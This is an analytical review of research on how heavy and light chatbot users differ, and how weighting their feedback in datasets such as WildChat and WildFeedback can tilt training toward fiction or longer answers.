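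Suppose heavy users made up 2% of the people and supplied 80% of the conversations, as in the earlier example of 1,000 users. Programming would then make up 8.1% of the data under activity weighting and 5.2% under user weighting, while travel would make up 1.6% under activity weighting and 3.2% under user weighting. A model trained on the activity-weighted data would be trained on half as many travel questions, which might matter for unusual ones, though the data would still cover the subject.

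These are differences in tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure preferences between answers, so they can't say whether heavy and light users who ask the same question want different replies. Only such a difference would bias a reward model's scores, because the prompt already shows what the conversation is about. Longer sentences don't prove that preferences differ either, because a person who writes at length may still want a short answer.

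The study's instructions to GPT-4o-mini mention checking whether the user gave positive or negative feedback, but the paper reports no results on this. A count of this feedback, split by how active users were, would have shown whether heavy users complain more often per message.

People's mix of tasks can affect how much they complain, even if they all have the same tastes. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by 2.7 to 1 for technical help, which includes programming, and by more than 7 to 1 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play. People who program more would therefore send more complaints, and a developer who compared complaint rates without separating tasks could wrongly conclude that these people are harder to please.

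### Whether heavy users get better results

Heavy users also seemed to succeed more often. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task, completed part of it or made no real progress. Heavy users had higher completion rates for eight of the nine kinds of task. The gap was 19.3 percentage points for summarising and 15.1 for translating or converting something, but only 3.6 for looking up a fact. For finding a website, heavy users' completion rate was 4.8 points lower.

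The label behind these figures is not very reliable. To test it, Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled the same 300 conversations, drawn from WildChat because the Copilot data was private. They agreed on 62%, whereas chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, based on the labels they published. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25.

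In more than half of their disagreements, one marked the conversation as completed and the other did not. Most of these conversations had no definite task, such as one where the user types "Hi" and the assistant asks how it can help. GPT-4o-mini tended to mark such conversations as failures, so a person who arrives with a clear request scores higher than one who is only looking around, even if the assistant serves both equally well.

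The researchers estimate that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of all WildChat conversations. Those figures are higher because the model labels most conversations as completed, and the researchers usually agreed with that label. They agreed much less often when the model labeled a conversation a failure. One researcher accepted 55 of 93 such labels and the other only 13 of 98. A user's completion rate depends on how many of their conversations are labeled failures, so the comparison between users relies on these unreliable labels.

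Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a measure of how concrete a task is. Heavy users plausibly make more concrete requests, which could make their feedback either more positive or more negative. A concrete request makes the assistant more likely to answer correctly, but it also makes errors easier for the user to notice.

### Whether light users become heavy users

If light users gradually turned into heavy ones, heavy users' feedback would show what everyone will eventually want, which would be a good reason to weight feedback by activity. Hicke and Tomlinson tested this idea by following individual people. They divided each person's active days into quarters, using at most the first fifty days and leaving out anyone active on fewer than four. They compared the first quarter with the last, using a test based on each person's own change.

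Individual users changed little over their time on Copilot. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, and their completion rate rose by at most 2%. The gaps between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes and appeared early in their use. If anything, people's use narrowed over time, with the number of different tasks and subjects per quarter falling by roughly 10–30%.

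Overall Copilot use changed about three times as much as individual users' behavior did. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten, and requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this change came from new users, though from the totals alone it would look as if existing users were learning. Among people active on one to four days, those who joined later already behaved differently from those who joined earlier.

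Because the end date was fixed, anyone who first appeared after 5 September could not reach 26 active days and was counted as a light user. These late arrivals behaved more like heavy users, so including them probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The test is better at ruling out slow learning than fast learning, because a heavy user's first quarter covers at least six active days, which is long enough to form habits. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that people do form habits quickly. They took the opening messages of 2,032 regular WildChat users and separated each task from the words around it, such as "please" or "can you". New kinds of task kept appearing at a steady rate, but new ways of asking soon became rare. By the twentieth conversation, the average person had brought about 14 kinds of task but used only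 three or four kinds of phrasing.

Users' early habits lasted. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. People did begin to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Even with practice, different users did not converge on the same phrasing. Because each person's habits tend to last, a hundred conversations from one heavy user may contain only a handful of ways of asking, which makes heavy users' data more repetitive than its volume suggests.

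ChatGPT use appears less stable. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per weekly active user had grown within every group of people who signed up at about the same time. The share of messages unrelated to work also rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mainly because use changed within those groups rather than because new users joined. They suggest that the models improved and that people slowly discovered new uses.

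But a group's averages can change even if its members don't. If occasional users drop out, the average number of messages per remaining user rises. If some people move their office work to a company account, which the study excludes, the group's remaining messages become less work-related. Following the same individuals, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, avoids most of this problem.

Karnam and colleagues also followed individuals, and their donors' conversations did cover a wider range of topics over time. A standard index of diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index uses natural logarithms, that is roughly the difference between using ChatGPT for three equally common topics and using it for five or six. The donors had been active for nearly two years on average, during which ChatGPT gained voice and image features, while the Copilot study lasted six months. Habits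 that look fixed over six months may well change over two years as the product does. But the donors had stayed with ChatGPT and used it a lot, so their history doesn't show that a typical light user's topics would also broaden.

### Long membership and heavy use

In research, "experienced" users are often people who signed up long ago, and they aren't necessarily heavy users. Someone who joined in 2023 and asks one question a month is a light user, while a new subscriber who works with the assistant all day is a heavy user from the first week.

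*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used data from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing members were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Among people who had joined a year earlier, 38% of conversations were about personal matters, compared with 44% among the newest users. AI research and revising manuscripts were among the requests whose users had, on average, been members longest, while haikus and sports scores were among those whose users had joined most recently.

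These differences resemble the ones between Copilot's heavy and light users, and experienced users overlap with heavy users. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined ChatGPT earlier consistently sent more messages. Anthropic also sampled conversations instead of people, so the heaviest users in each of its groups count for more. Some of the apparent effect of experience could therefore be an effect of heavy use, and Anthropic does not separate the two.

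It found that longer-standing members were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. The additional follow-up turns give developers more chances to collect corrections as feedback.

Anthropic leans towards the view that people learn to use Claude better. Longer-standing members' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, in Claude's judgement. The gap fell to about 3 points when comparing only people with the same narrow task, and was about 4 after further adjustments for the model, country and type of use. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison is between different people at one point in time, and those who found Claude disappointing had already left. The Copilot results make it more likely that a good part of the gap was there from the start.

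OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures intensity of use more directly, by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces while working out an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests, very roughly, that these heavy users sent a little over twice as many messages and that harder requests account for the rest of the difference. The comparison leaves out the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT for free.

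Heavy use is not a reliable sign of professional expertise either. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that early-career workers sent many more messages in ChatGPT Enterprise than their senior colleagues. A developer who gave heavy users extra weight on the assumption that they know more would need other evidence for that assumption.

### WildChat and the missing light users

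Much public research on feedback relies on WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on a later release of WildChat, using only conversations from before September 2024, and found that its population was unusual. They compared its mix of tasks and subjects with Copilot's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and grows the more they differ.

| Compared with all WildChat users | Kinds of task | Subjects |
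|---|---|---|
| Copilot light users | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Copilot heavy users | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat as a whole was closer to Copilot's heavy users than to its light users, but not very close to either. Even WildChat's light users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, well above the figures for Copilot's heavy users. This is probably because people reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Someone who visited WildChat twice may have been using other assistants every day. Giving every WildChat user equal weight would therefore still give the average preference of an unusual group.

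Differences between light and heavy users were also much smaller in WildChat, but this may be because of how the data identifies people. Copilot used logins and cookies, while WildChat has only a scrambled version of each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. One person who connects from home, work and a phone can look like three light users, and everyone in an office can look like one heavy user. Both errors blur the contrast between the groups. They don't affect the comparison of WildChat as a whole with Copilot, which doesn't require identifying users.

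To reduce this problem, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, about 0.17% of the total, but 21% of the conversations. Among the remaining addresses, heavy users did less creative writing than light users (14.9% against 21.6%). The filter could have hidden the opposite pattern among the busiest addresses, so this result does not rule out the claim that heavy users raise the share of fiction in WildChat.

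Some of the busiest addresses belong to programs. In the full release, 39% of conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. The most common of these openings, instructions for a chat character in an online game, appears 200,698 times. Karnam and colleagues count 2.6 million addresses in the full release, nearly 95% of them with a single conversation. They report an average of 1.8 conversations per address, with a standard deviation of 247.9, which implies an effective number of users of about 140. An activity-weighted average over the whole dataset would depend mostly on a few automated senders, so a developer has to remove them before measuring inequality among people.

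## WildChat: how heavy users tilt a dataset towards fiction

Hicke and Tomlinson report that nine of the ten most common automated openings in WildChat arrived in bursts after September 2024. The first release stops at the end of April 2024, so it shows more clearly how heavy human users affect a dataset.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the *WildChat* dataset by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, and letting anyone use them free and without an account. Visitors had to accept the terms and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. In just under 13 months, this produced about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

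Links to the chatbots spread through several Reddit forums, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted to write things they would not write under a registered name. The most common jailbreak in the data, a prompt meant to get a model past its safety rules, was an instruction to write explicit interactive stories. Only 211 users sent it, but they sent it 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each.

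### How much fiction, and from how many people

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found fiction in 195,271 of the 573,453 English conversations in this release, or 34%. In about half of those 195,271 conversations, the user asked for fan fiction, which borrows characters from existing works. A little over a quarter of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

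If they picked that conversation at random, 7.1% is an estimate of the share under user weighting. The share under activity weighting is 34%, which is 27 percentage points higher. The gap in the invented example of 1,000 users was 23 points.

The classifier is unlikely to have caused the tilt towards fiction. Gupta and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the first three exchanges of each conversation and a broad definition of fiction, covering anything imaginative, speculative or not grounded in fact. They added one example, in which a user asks what would have happened if Arya, from *Game of Thrones*, had been a lady. To reduce the number of conversations to classify, they first removed those containing terms such as "python", "email" or "cover letter", which may have excluded a few stories.

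All three researchers then labelled 300 random conversations themselves. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.90, and settled on a consensus label for each. Of the conversations the model had marked as fiction, 97% were fiction by that consensus, and the model had found 94% of the fiction in the sample. A search for words such as "story" and "script" gave almost the same total, 35%, but largely by coincidence, because the two methods overlapped on only about half of the conversations.

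The number of users is less certain. Gupta and colleagues report that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They merged 12,947 IP addresses into 10,082 estimated users. These totals presumably cover only people who asked for fiction, since the whole release has over 200,000 addresses. If so, the top 2% are about 200 people who average more than 770 fiction conversations each, while everyone else averages fewer than four. The effective number of users for the fiction conversations is then at most about 315.

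The merging rule treats two addresses as one person if they are in the same state or region and sent nearly identical prompts of more than 30 characters. This links the addresses of someone who connects from home and from a library. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it also merges strangers who pasted the same popular prompt from the internet, which would exaggerate the concentration.

Merging absorbed 2,865 addresses. In the worst case, where every merge was wrong and all the absorbed addresses ended up among the top 2% of users, 80% of the fiction would come from 24% of addresses, which is much less extreme than 2% but still very uneven. The rule can also make the opposite error, because it misses people who changed address and never repeated a prompt.

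Heavy users also determined which stories the dataset contains. The 2017 video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* accounts for 22,381 conversations, which is 11.5% of the fiction and nearly 4% of all the English conversations. When only one conversation per user is counted, the game drops far down the list of most popular subjects, and *Game of Thrones* and Pokémon join the top.

### Why another study found less creative writing among heavy users

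Hicke and Tomlinson found less creative writing among WildChat's heavy users than among its light users, which seems to contradict the claim that heavy users tilt the dataset towards fiction. Most of the conflict comes from Hicke and Tomlinson's filter, which removed every address with more than 161 conversations. The top 2% in Gupta and colleagues' study averaged nearly five times that many fiction conversations, so the filter must have removed many of them, except where one person's conversations were spread over several addresses.

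They also averaged differently, first within each day a person was active, then across that person's days, and finally across people. If someone asks for 60 stories on Monday and one piece of code on Tuesday, this method counts their use as half fiction. Counting every conversation equally would make it 98% fiction.

Activity was measured in days, which can miss people who write in bursts. One user in the fiction study held more than 900 conversations over eleven months, most of them in a few weeks.

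The two results are therefore compatible. Among people with moderate numbers of conversations, those who came back on more days did less creative writing, while a small group with hundreds or thousands of conversations supplied most of the fiction. Hicke and Tomlinson used a later release and included all its languages, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

Hicke and Tomlinson's light users devoted 21.6% of their conversations to creative writing, three times the 7.1% that Gupta and colleagues found with one conversation per user, although both methods stop prolific users from dominating. Hicke and Tomlinson's category includes poems, songs and editing, but it is unclear whether that explains the whole gap, so the 7.1% is best treated as a rough figure. Both shares are well below 34%, so the tilt is in the same direction whichever is used.

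### What a repeated request means

Many of these users opened one conversation after another with almost the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues measured this by converting each opening prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouping prompts whose numbers nearly coincided, and calculating for each user

$$\text{repetition}=1-\frac{\text{groups of prompts}}{\text{fiction conversations}}$$

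A person whose ten conversations fall into four groups scores 60%. The average score was 42% among the 4,413 users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the most active 2% of them (88 people), and 85% among the ten most active.

Part of this rise occurs because the maximum possible score increases with the number of conversations. Someone with two conversations can score at most 50%, even if the prompts are identical, while someone with 1,000 can reach 99.9%. An average of 42% is therefore high for a group in which many people have only a few conversations. Light users may repeat themselves almost as readily as heavy users, though far fewer times in total.

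Gupta and colleagues think many people repeat a prompt because they enjoy getting a different story from the same set-up each time. They compare these users to audiobook listeners who play the same trilogy over and over, and cite Reddit users who call AI story generators addictive.

The researchers also see signs of "re-rolling", a gaming term for restarting until the opening conditions are right. The most prolific user started the same *Doki Doki* scene, or one very like it, thousands of times. Eventually this user would usually add part of the model's last reply to the prompt, presumably because that version was worth continuing. One person can reject some versions and enjoy others while sending the same prompt every time. The researchers say they would have to talk to users to know their motives.

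*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to label each user message in WildChat for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. One sign of dissatisfaction, "revision", applies when a user asks for a changed answer or "repeatedly asks similar questions". When human experts labelled a sample, revision accounted for 50.4% of the dissatisfaction they found.

The user with more than 900 conversations shows what this can do. Over several sessions, this person asked for dozens of versions of a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington. Applying Shi and colleagues' definitions to four of the messages gives these labels:

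| Message | In separate conversations, as sent | If all four were in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June, 15:38: asks for the story | No feedback | No feedback |
| 28 June, 16:21: same request, with a magical scarf and more plot | No feedback | Dissatisfied (revision) |
| Follow-up to that story: the couple have a son | Probably no feedback | Probably no feedback |
| 7 July: same request, with a new subplot about her father | No feedback | Dissatisfied (revision) |

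The labels differ because the classifier compares each message only with the previous reply in the same conversation. The first message of a new conversation has no previous reply, so it counts as a new topic even if the user sent the same prompt an hour earlier. The classifier therefore misses most of the repetition that Gupta and colleagues measured, because they compared opening prompts.

A developer would see this if they linked each user's conversations or if their product had a regenerate button. Dozens of versions of one story could then look like dozens of complaints, and the prompts would not show whether the user was annoyed or having fun.

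The damage from a wrong label depends on how the developer builds preference pairs. A developer might pair each story with the next version and mark the later one as preferred. If the user only wanted variety, neither version tends to be better, since both came from the same model and the same prompt. These pairs add noise, and a reward model would learn to score the versions about equally.

In one version of their method, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the preferred answer, guided by a summary of what the user seemed to want. When a message is mistaken for a complaint, the resulting preference pair consistently pushes the model away from a story the user may have liked and towards GPT-4o's idea of an improvement. If users are weighted by activity, one person's habit could supply thousands of these pairs.

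A developer who can link conversations can get a better signal by checking whether a user pastes part of a reply into the next prompt, since that reply was probably the one worth keeping.

### How the tilt can reach models and tests

Safety filters remove only part of the extra fiction. By Gupta and colleagues' counts, dropping every conversation with a toxic message would lower the share of fiction in the English data from 34% to 27%.

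A few heavy users supply most of the stories. Their tastes are most likely to matter within fiction, since the prompt shows when a user wants a story.

Shi and colleagues turned 148,715 conversations with follow-up turns into 20,281 preference pairs. They kept the users in their test set out of the training set, but they describe no cap on pairs per user and no balancing between users. They wanted the test to reflect the majority's preferences, so they sorted prompts into 70 groups and picked the ten prompts with the most typical preferences from each. Because this method counts prompts rather than people, a user with hundreds of similar requests could make an unusual preference look typical, although the researchers removed duplicates afterwards.

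The share of these pairs that came from heavy fiction users is unknown. Requests repeated in a new conversation get no label, so the users who repeat themselves most may make up a smaller share of *WildFeedback* than of WildChat.

Training on the pairs raised the win rate of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test questions. The rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% after adjustment for answer length. Phi-3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's answers to prompts from a standard dataset. Much of the gain therefore did not depend on WildChat's users. Qwen 2, a model from Alibaba, did slightly better when trained with the standard prompts than with the WildChat pairs. None of these comparisons varied the weight given to each user.

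WildChat also supplies test questions, which can influence which models developers release. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 1,024 tasks drawn from WildChat. It kept only the last conversation from each device and discarded requests that closely resembled one another, so that no single user could fill the test with one story.

Lin and colleagues' next step partly restored heavy users' influence. After removing easy tasks, they sampled 1,500 of the rest so that the mix of categories resembled the original dataset's, then checked them by hand. The original mix counts every conversation from heavy users, so a model's overall score can still give creative writing roughly the weight that heavy users gave it, even though the individual tasks come from different devices. Gupta and colleagues' figures suggest that matching a mix that counted each user equally would have produced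 far less fiction.

Zhao and colleagues provide the closest thing to direct evidence about a trained model. They trained Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the raw conversations collected up to July 2023 and called the result WildLlama. They split any conversation longer than 2,048 tokens into several, so a long exchange produced more training examples than a short one. They used the same training settings as Vicuna, another open model of the same size, to make the comparison fair.

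WildLlama scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, an 80-question test, against 6.13 for Vicuna. It was strong in role play and coding and weaker at extracting information from a text. That fits a dataset full of stories and code, but each of the eight categories has only about ten questions. WildChat also differs from Vicuna's data in other ways, such as its languages and the models that wrote the answers. Zhao and colleagues did not train a second version on one conversation per user, so one cannot use their result to separate the influence of heavy users from that of WildChat's visitors in general.

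## Answer length: whether feedback from heavy users favours longer replies

People who want fiction ask for it in their prompts, so a reward model can learn their preferences about stories without changing how it scores recipes. A preference for long or short replies may not show in the prompt, because two people can send the same question and want very different lengths. Heavy users' preferences can lengthen everyone's answers only if heavy users like long answers more than light users do, or at least tolerate them more. Their feedback must also reflect this difference, and training on it must make the model's replies longer.

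### How much people like long answers

Jin and colleagues had a model infer preferences from the messages of 5,000 randomly chosen WildChat users.

| Subject | Preferences | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Full and informative 49.9%, concise 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Expertise | Expert level 59.8%, suitable for beginners 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Tone | Serious and professional 84.5%, casual and humorous 4.9% | 10.6% |
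| Structure | Clearly structured 77.1%, free-form 9.1% | 13.8% |

Among users with a clear preference about detail, 58% wanted full answers. This figure counts each user equally, and activity weighting could give a different result. If heavy users were 2% of people and supplied 80% of the feedback, as in the earlier example, activity weighting would move the average by about 8 points for every 10-point difference between heavy and light users. If heavy users were 10 points less likely than light users to want full answers, the 58% would fall to just over 50%.

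The labels are also rough. Most addresses in WildChat's full release have only one conversation, so the model probably had little evidence for many people, yet it found a clear preference about detail for 86% of them. If someone asked for an essay once, the model could easily have labelled them as preferring long answers.

Ratings of competing answers are better evidence. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues used to test reweighting. For PRISM, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, with the other features and the model held constant. For relevance to the prompt, the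 next strongest feature, the difference was 3.7 points.

These answers were short, though, with a median of 57 words, and a length cap cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. People who prefer an 80-word answer to a 40-word one may not prefer 1,000 words to 500.

Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people tend to reward shorter answers. With differences this large, weighting people by activity could shift the average substantially. If activity is as uneven as in the example of 1,000 users, a correlation of just 0.1 between activity and the weight on length would raise the average from 0.23 to about 0.33, and a correlation of −0.1 would lower it to about 0.13.

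### Whether heavy users want more or less

Neither study compares heavy and light users' preferences about length. PRISM records how often its participants used language models, so researchers could make the comparison with public data. Chen and colleagues instead used that information to check whether frequent users' ratings matched their stated priorities more closely, and detected no difference.

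Another of their tests comes closer to this question. They predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher, then let the effect of length and the other features vary with the participant's demographics and experience with AI. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points, from 65.8%. If experienced users had a much stronger preference for long answers, the extra information should have improved accuracy. But the test added many characteristics at once, and noise from the others could have hidden a modest effect of experience.

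There are good reasons to expect heavy users to prefer either longer or shorter replies than light users do. They may want more depth, since Copilot's heavy users did more programming and professional writing than light users, and such work often needs a full answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which concerns how AI agents remember users' preferences, predicts that people who enjoy demanding thought will prefer detailed replies. But it also cites a study of a music recommender in which some people of this type called the explanations unnecessary.

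People who read many answers may instead prefer shorter ones. In the earlier example of 100 users, each heavy user sent 360 messages a month and each light user six. If every reply were 200 words longer and users read them in full at 240 words a minute, a heavy user would spend five more hours a month reading, and a light user five more minutes.

Heavy users may also tolerate long answers without liking them, because people who dislike long answers use the assistant less. Users who don't care about length pick the longer answer half the time, so their votes don't reward length. But if light users prefer short answers, thousands of indifferent votes from heavy users dilute that preference, and the reward model penalises length less than it would if each user were weighted equally.

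### Why complaints about short answers may leave more evidence

A user who needs more detail has to ask for it, and the transcript records the request. It doesn't record when a user skims an answer that is too long, or gets annoyed and closes the window. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants were more likely to scan the longer answers for what they needed, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer answers.

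The usual feedback categories make this imbalance hard to measure because none of them covers answers that contain too much. A request to shorten an answer would count as a correction or a rephrasing, along with many unrelated complaints. Requests for clarification don't measure how often answers are too short either, since a missing fact may take only a few words to add.

PRISM is a useful comparison because its researchers asked participants for written comments after each conversation, so people did not have to volunteer a complaint. Chen and colleagues searched these comments with word-matching rules and found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. The rules missed roughly four in five requests of each kind, so they probably don't explain the gap. The simplest explanation is that the answers were short. A developer who sees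 many requests for more detail therefore cannot assume that complaints about long answers are missing from the feedback.

What people wrote did reflect their tastes. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

The best evidence that users stop writing when a chat becomes inconvenient comes from research on slow answers. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Congestion at the companies running the models sometimes caused delays unrelated to the answers' content. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on votes. WildChat users were also less likely to continue after a delayed reply.

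That study separated delay from length, so it does not show that long answers drive people away. But reading a long answer also takes time, and it is reasonable to infer that some users respond the same way. Suppose that 100 answers are too short and 100 are too long, and that users write back about 50 of the short ones but only 10 of the long ones. The developer would see five requests for more text for every request for less, although the two faults were equally common.

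User weighting cannot correct this, because it cannot add complaints that are missing from the data. Heavy users might supply some of these complaints, since someone who depends on an assistant has a reason to type "shorter, please" and carry on, while an occasional visitor can leave. If so, heavy users' feedback would contain more complaints about long answers than light users' feedback, and activity weighting would favour shorter replies. This is speculation, but it is as plausible as the opposite.

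### What training on follow-up turns did

Training on follow-up turns can lengthen answers even if no user prefers longer ones. In one conversation that Jin and colleagues reproduce, the user asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones. In their labels, the second message counts as feedback on the first answer. If a model then revised the first answer to satisfy both messages, it might list 40 themes, and training would favour the longer list even though the user had been happy to ask twice.

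The researchers guarded against this by telling the model not to make revisions much longer unless the user explicitly asked. They also kept only pairs whose rejected answer was at least 1,878 long, presumably in characters, because short rejected answers tended to come from unclear prompts. This filter would also have removed many complaints about answers that were too brief.

A second method covered requests without a follow-up. The model wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scored them using a summary of the user's tastes. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. In both methods, the training prompt also included the summary, so the model could learn to match the length of its answers to each user's taste for detail. This gives developers a way to use heavy users' feedback without applying their tastes to everyone.

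The user summaries seem to have worked. Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each and asked o3, an OpenAI model, whether each user would prefer Llama 3.1 8B's replies to ChatGPT's original ones. Before training, Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons. After training on revisions, and with a summary of the user in the prompt, it won 54.9%. On fit with the user's tastes alone, its win rate rose from 38.2% to 62.5%.

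They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge is given no information about the user. They report win rates with and without an adjustment for length, but no answer lengths. The adjusted rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's, so a higher raw rate suggests that length helped.

| Training | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Difference |
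|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.8% | 20.9% | +0.9 |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 31.0% | 34.7% | −3.7 |
| Revisions based on the user's feedback | 38.5% | 35.2% | +3.3 |
| Scores that ignored the user's tastes | 73.3% | 77.0% | −3.7 |
| Scores that took the user's tastes into account | 83.4% | 77.9% | +5.5 |

With both methods, length went from a disadvantage to an advantage when the models were trained on information about users, so those models probably wrote longer answers. This is indirect evidence that WildChat users' preference for length passed into a model, but it isn't specific to heavy users. The researchers had removed everyone with more than 100 conversations, and half of the users in their table preferred full answers. Training on users' behaviour doesn't always have this effect. Meta, for example, found that length barely changed when it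 trained an assistant on users' reactions.

Another of their tests addressed concentration more directly, but not length. They trained one model on feedback from 1,268 users and another on a similar amount from only ten. The first did consistently better on conversations with WildChat users, so feedback from a few people was less useful than a similar amount from many.

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a complaint is useful or only the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or by revising the original answer in line with the complaint. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate about 20,000 answers of each kind. These are the results with prompts from WildChat:

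| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revised to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints helped on MT-Bench, whose questions are short, and hurt on WildBench, whose prompts are over five times as long on average. Results with LMSYS prompts were similar, except that the complaints' content made no difference to Mistral on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows such instructions less closely. An answer padded with material from a later request would also follow them less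 closely, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether the trained models wrote longer replies.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame part of this result on the AI judges. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without it. With the feedback, the stronger model dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of revisions, up from 70%, and the weaker model did so in 53%, up from 26%. But when only the revision made with feedback dealt with the complaint, an AI judge preferred it 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. In separate tests with planted errors, the judge tended to favour changes of style over corrections.

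They didn't train a model on the revisions, and their measure of success favours revisions written with access to the complaint. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the labels for real conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Still, a benchmark scored by an AI judge may miss improvements that the user who complained would notice.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoided revisions altogether. Their method compares how likely the model finds each token of the original answer with and without sight of the user's next message:

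$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

$x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's next message, $y_i$ the token in question and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with negative $A_i$ less likely. In one example, a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and objects. The extra words become less likely, so a complaint about length can shorten answers directly.

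The researchers trained models on about 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*, after leaving out roughly 6,000 in which the user never wrote back. This removed any conversation that a user abandoned because the first answer was too long. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model also followed instructions slightly better. The researchers report neither answer lengths nor raw win rates, so any change in length is unknown.

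In their experiments with simulated users, a model could learn a style quickly. One simulated user wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges in over 95%. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Training can evidently teach a model to give short answers as readily as long ones. But these simulated users commented on style after every answer and never left, so complaints about length always reached the model.

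### How Chatbot Arena corrects votes for length

A vote between two answers captures some of what follow-up turns miss, because a person who finds one answer too long can choose the other without typing a complaint. But votes are also biased by length, since people tend to choose the longer answer even when the extra text adds little. A longer answer also takes longer to appear, but the delay is probably not why people choose it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues ruled out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

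Chatbot Arena, the voting site that LMArena runs, adjusts its rankings for this bias. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength $\beta$ for each AI model in place of a score for each answer, and adds a term for the two answers' lengths, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\,\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}\right)$$

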